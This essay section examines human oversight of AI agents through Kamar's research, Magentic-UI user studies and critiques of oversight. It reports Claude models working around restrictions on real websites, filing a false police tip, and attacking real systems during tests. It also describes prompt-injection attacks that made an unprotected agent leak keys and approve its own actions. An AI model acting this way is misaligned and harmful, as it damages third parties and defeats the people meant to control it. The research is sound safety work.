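### Claude on real websites

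In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Kamar had described the same pattern the year before, though the comparison is an inference that she does not draw herself.

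In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, an incident covered by Fortune and The Business Times. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Magentic-One* had listed filing forms, deleting files and sending emails among the actions that are hard to undo. The worst actions its agents attempted had failed because people were watching or because the agents lacked the tools, whereas Haiku had a working web form and nobody noticed the submission in time.

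Some earlier incidents at Anthropic resemble the blind-spot research even more closely. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

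This looks like the ambulance problem in reverse. Ramakrishnan and colleagues worried about an agent that learns in a simulator and then acts in the real world, whereas Claude was acting in the real world but had been told to treat it as a simulator. In both cases the agent lacks the information that would show it that a different action is right.

But missing information can't fully explain the behaviour, because when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. A driving agent that saw the ambulance and kept going would need a different remedy from one that couldn't see it. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also says the models never tried to hide what they had done and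 sometimes tried to stop the task.

### How far the older methods still work

The lesson about corrections probably applies best to agents. Developers learned about the password reset and the false tip from what agents did, and no set of model answers would have contained either. Researchers also still group errors. The Magentic-One team used GPT-4o to identify problems in logs of the system's test runs and merge similar ones into categories. The second most common category was declaring a task finished without properly checking the result, which can easily cause an agent to miss its own errors.

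Listing an agent's possible mistakes has become much harder. The agent in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' version of Flappy Bird could only go up or do nothing, so a teacher could judge every choice. An agent with a browser can send any text to any website. Before Magentic-One, nobody would have thought to label freedom-of-information requests as acceptable or unacceptable.

Labelling an agent's work also takes more effort. Almost anyone can tell a white dog from a cat at a glance, but a reviewer judging an agent may have to follow dozens of steps and know what the user would have wanted. Magentic-One could take tens of minutes over a single task. Lakkaraju and colleagues allowed for this in principle by assigning a higher labelling cost to longer texts, but they checked a fifth of all suspicious cases, which a company with hundreds of millions of transcripts could not do.

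Models can do some of the reading, as GPT-4o did for Magentic-One, which may make labels easy to get again. But the reviewing model may have the same blind spots as the agent. In the simulated market, where one model after another readily accepted the first offer, a reviewer built on any of them might not have recognised this as an error.

The kind of ignorance has also changed, so the 2020 work on side effects is a better guide to current agents than the two studies of blind spots. The cat classifier had never encountered a white dog. An agent that drafts a request under a freedom-of-information law evidently has information about the law but lacks any indication that the user would object. More training data about the world won't necessarily supply that, because whether someone objects depends on the person and the occasion; a journalist, for example, might be delighted to find the request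 already drafted.

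## How people are meant to oversee agents

If an agent can't recognise its own errors, someone else has to catch them. In her Tech Brew interview, Kamar gave that job to people unless a system is almost perfect. She didn't say how close, but the Princeton researchers' standard for unsupervised high-stakes work starts at 99.9%.

Until then, people need the informed trust that lets them step in when an agent goes wrong. In the interview with Microsoft, Kamar compared an agent to a new colleague, whom a team has to learn to trust. Suppose an agent proposes to look up some information, write an email and then query a database. The user might ask to do the database step together, send the agent to a different database, or reject the plan and stop.

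Kamar suggested on From Startup to Exit that experts might approve only the final result in easier or less critical cases. This is much lighter oversight, because the expert has to judge a finished answer without having followed the work behind it.

### Learning where an AI system errs

Kamar's idea of trust goes back to experiments with simpler systems, in which an AI recommends an answer and a person accepts or overrides it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) describes how such a team depends on the person's mental model, their idea of when the AI is right or wrong. Crowd workers checked products from an imaginary factory for defects with an AI's help. They earned money for accepting a correct recommendation, lost more for accepting a wrong one, and could do the check themselves instead.

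Teams did better when the AI's errors consistently followed a simple rule. If the AI always fails on large blue objects, for example, people soon learn to check those themselves. They learn much less when the rule combines several features, or when the AI fails on large blue objects only some of the time. Two systems with the same accuracy can therefore differ quite a lot in how useful they are.

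An update can make this knowledge out of date. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), the same six researchers proposed a compatibility score to measure the damage:

compatibility = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model gets right

Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 90, but all 10 of the new model's errors fall among the 80 that the old model got right. Compatibility is then 70/80, or 0.875. Suppose also that the user has learned exactly which 80 cases to leave to the old model and does the other 20 without mistakes.

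| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 80 cases the user leaves to it | 80 | 70 |
| Right on the 20 cases the user does | 0 | 20 |
| Model's accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Team's accuracy if the user's habits stay the same | 100% | 90% |

The update makes the model ten points more accurate but the team ten points less accurate, because the model improves only on cases where the user ignores it and makes new errors only on cases where the user has stopped checking. The researchers' experiments with people confirmed that a more accurate but incompatible update can hurt a team's performance.

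Training normally penalises every error. Their remedy was to add an extra penalty when the new model makes an error on a case that the old model got right. Developers choose the size of this penalty, which determines how much accuracy they give up for compatibility. On data about reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, they could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy.

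This is harder to apply to agents. The score assumes that a model either gets a case right or doesn't, but many agents complete a task on one run and fail it on the next, so their users have less of a pattern to learn. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve unsolved problems in how people and agents communicate, including behaving consistently and telling users what an agent can do.

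Having an AI explain its answers can increase users' trust without improving their mental model of when it is right. Kamar and seven colleagues tested explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), using product reviews and questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the people. Together they did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

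### Magentic-UI

Kamar's lab built a version of informed trust into Magentic-UI, which it released in May 2025. The system adapts Magentic-One, the lab's earlier team of agents, and treats the user as a member of the team.

The user and the lead agent first plan the task together. The agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then writes a plan in plain English, which the user can edit and must accept before anything else happens. Someone buying a laptop charger might see that the agent plans to search Amazon and tell it that only Microsoft sells the official one. Correcting the plan takes seconds and could avoid having to run the whole task again. But Mozannar, Kamar and colleagues found that agents often did more within a step than its description mentioned, so a user who approves a plan may not know everything the agents will do.

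During shared execution, the user can pause the agents at any time and take over their browser, for example to pick a different seat on a shuttle bus. The agents are instructed to ask the user for help only when the task needs clarifying or they are stuck. The developers chose that rule by informal trial because the data doesn't show when an interruption would have been worthwhile. The rule doesn't address blind spots, since an agent that hasn't noticed its error has no reason to ask.

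To determine when an agent needs the user's approval, developers first label each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, so a separate language model decides for each click whether to ask the user. This reduces the number of requests, but a risky action labelled possibly irreversible reaches the user only if that model recognises the risk.

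A language model turns the record of a finished task, including the user's corrections, into a plan that the user can save and run again. This form of memory covers part of what Kamar asked for in 2024, but it doesn't include general preferences, so a user who has already said they are vegan may have to say so again.

To test whether a person's involvement helps, the team ran the system on 162 GAIA questions with a language model playing the user. One simulated user ran on a stronger model than the agents did. Another ran on the same model as the agents but had human-written notes on how to solve each question.

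| Set-up | Questions answered correctly | Questions on which agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| No user | 30.3% | None |
| Simulated user with a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| Simulated user with notes | 51.9% | 10% |

Occasional help therefore made a large difference. It seems too generous, though, to call these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, as Mozannar and colleagues do because a real user can step in without being asked. When the agents produced no answer, the simulated user supplied one, which happened on 18% of questions in the version with notes. The notes often contained the answer, and despite careful prompting the simulated user revealed it in about 6% of cases. It also read everything it was sent and could not get bored. Most importantly, it only had to respond to requests and never had to do the hard part of oversight, which is noticing that something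 is going wrong.

### What people miss

The lab also watched 12 real people use Magentic-UI for an hour each. They all knew something about agents and ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes from a website, and working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They rated usability at about 75 out of 100, but only five said they would like to use the system often. Many liked being able to shape the plan. Half saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, though several wanted to approve payments.

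*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports how accurate the work was, apparently from the same sessions, since the tasks and many of the quotations match. Of 31 completed attempts at the three tasks, 16 ended with a wrong result. The aquarium task went wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the prices weren't from the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Having a person in charge didn't make the agents dependable, though without a comparison group the study can't show how much worse they would have done alone.

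The researchers then ran a second study to find a better way to present an agent's work. Twelve people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the figures are rough. By their own account, people often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, although the error was in how the agent had carried out one of the steps.

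For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record of the agent's work and compared this design with the ordinary display. Another 12 people judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. When people caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new design and 73% without it, too small a difference to mean much with so few people.

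From the published averages, one can also calculate that people missed 11 of 24 errors with each display. The difference in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected when using the ordinary display. But their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. That estimate is uncertain too, but it fits the 2021 result on explanations. Real users might do worse, because participants could redo the task in a browser, and several said they wouldn't normally make such an effort.

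Professionals take shortcuts as well. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers put much effort into instructions and plans but rarely watched agents work. Afterwards they often treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some were much stricter with important software, and one read and approved every line. Intervening partway through, as in Kamar's database example, didn't work well for everyone. One developer found that redirected agents rarely got back on track, and that it was better to stop them and start again with new instructions.

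### Why oversight may get harder

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that the problem behind these results goes deeper than poor interfaces. They say a person can oversee an agent only if they know enough about what it can do, can see clearly enough what it is doing, have real control over it, and have the chance to intervene in time. Developers tend to provide the controls but neglect the knowledge and visibility, partly because a confirmation button is much easier to build than an intelligible account of an agent's work. Kamar would probably agree with much of this, since her definition of informed trust requires both knowledge and visibility.

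The volume of an agent's work is one obstacle to overseeing it. Someone asked Magentic-One which two cities where US presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. Its five agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. A person supervising several such teams at once could hardly read it all, especially while the agents were still working. Mozannar and colleagues likewise say the main limit on running many agents in parallel is people's ability to oversee them.

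Checking only the result can miss a faulty method. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. It used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check, and the scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined the agent's steps. With a different fly, the same method could have given a wrong answer. An expert who approved only the final result, as Kamar suggested for less critical cases, would have had no reason to object.

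Passi and Singh also argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent and stop looking for mistakes. This complicates Kamar's condition, because people may oversee agents worst just before the agents become almost perfect, when errors are rare but still matter.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that users tire of an agent's repeated requests for permission and start clicking "yes" without reading them. They also expect supervisors to lose the skills they need, because people who stop writing code get worse at judging it. Their evidence comes mostly from older kinds of automation, other uses of AI and developers' own accounts, so how quickly either happens with agents is unknown.

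These criticisms are less independent than they seem, because Passi is an author of both papers and of the interview study. Data & Society (2026) lists him as a contract researcher at Microsoft. Grunde-McLaughlin did her work as an intern there. Much of the evidence against relying on human oversight therefore comes from people close to Kamar's old lab, who had little reason to make its approach look bad.

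### Replies from Kamar's own work

The best-tested safeguard is limiting the damage an agent can do when nobody is paying attention. Magentic-UI runs its browser and code in isolated containers without the user's saved logins, and it needs permission to visit websites outside an approved list. The team tried 24 attacks on it, including requests for private security keys, fake browser updates and web pages with instructions aimed at the agent. None succeeded against the standard version.

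The team also attacked a version with the protections switched off. Fake updates and similar tricks still failed, but hidden instructions got the agent to hand over private keys and search email for one-time login codes. They also got it to log in to its own control panel and approve its own actions. Kamar had insisted that agents must not be able to override human control, and an approval step can't prevent that if the agent can give the approval itself.

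The developers wrote all 24 attacks themselves, and a determined attacker might find others. The developers also counted it as a success when the system stopped and asked the user, without testing whether a busy user would refuse. Isolation would have contained these attacks even if the user had said yes. But it restricts what an agent can do, since an agent that sends email needs access to the user's account.

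Asking for approval only before irreversible actions should reduce fatigue, but several participants in the user study still found the requests excessive. Mozannar and colleagues suggest an agent could learn to ask less often as its user comes to trust it. They haven't tested this, and it could easily backfire, because the checklist study suggests people can become more confident without getting better at spotting errors.

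Shared planning has more support, at least from users. It catches misunderstandings that are visible at the start. It wouldn't have caught the estimated aquarium price, because the agent decided to estimate only after it failed to find the real price.

Memory remains untested with people because the user study was too short to include it. Making agents' errors predictable, the reply that follows most directly from Kamar's research, is also untested. Her 2019 experiments showed that it helps people working with simple classifiers, but the Magentic-UI studies didn't examine it.

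Kamar's remaining suggestion is to match oversight to the stakes. In the third study, which comes closest to testing final approval, participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers. If an agent is wrong 20% of the time and its reviewers do about as well as those participants, roughly 9 in 100 results will be both wrong and approved. That may be tolerable for restaurant recommendations, but it would be hard to accept in medicine, even for the easier cases Kamar had in mind.
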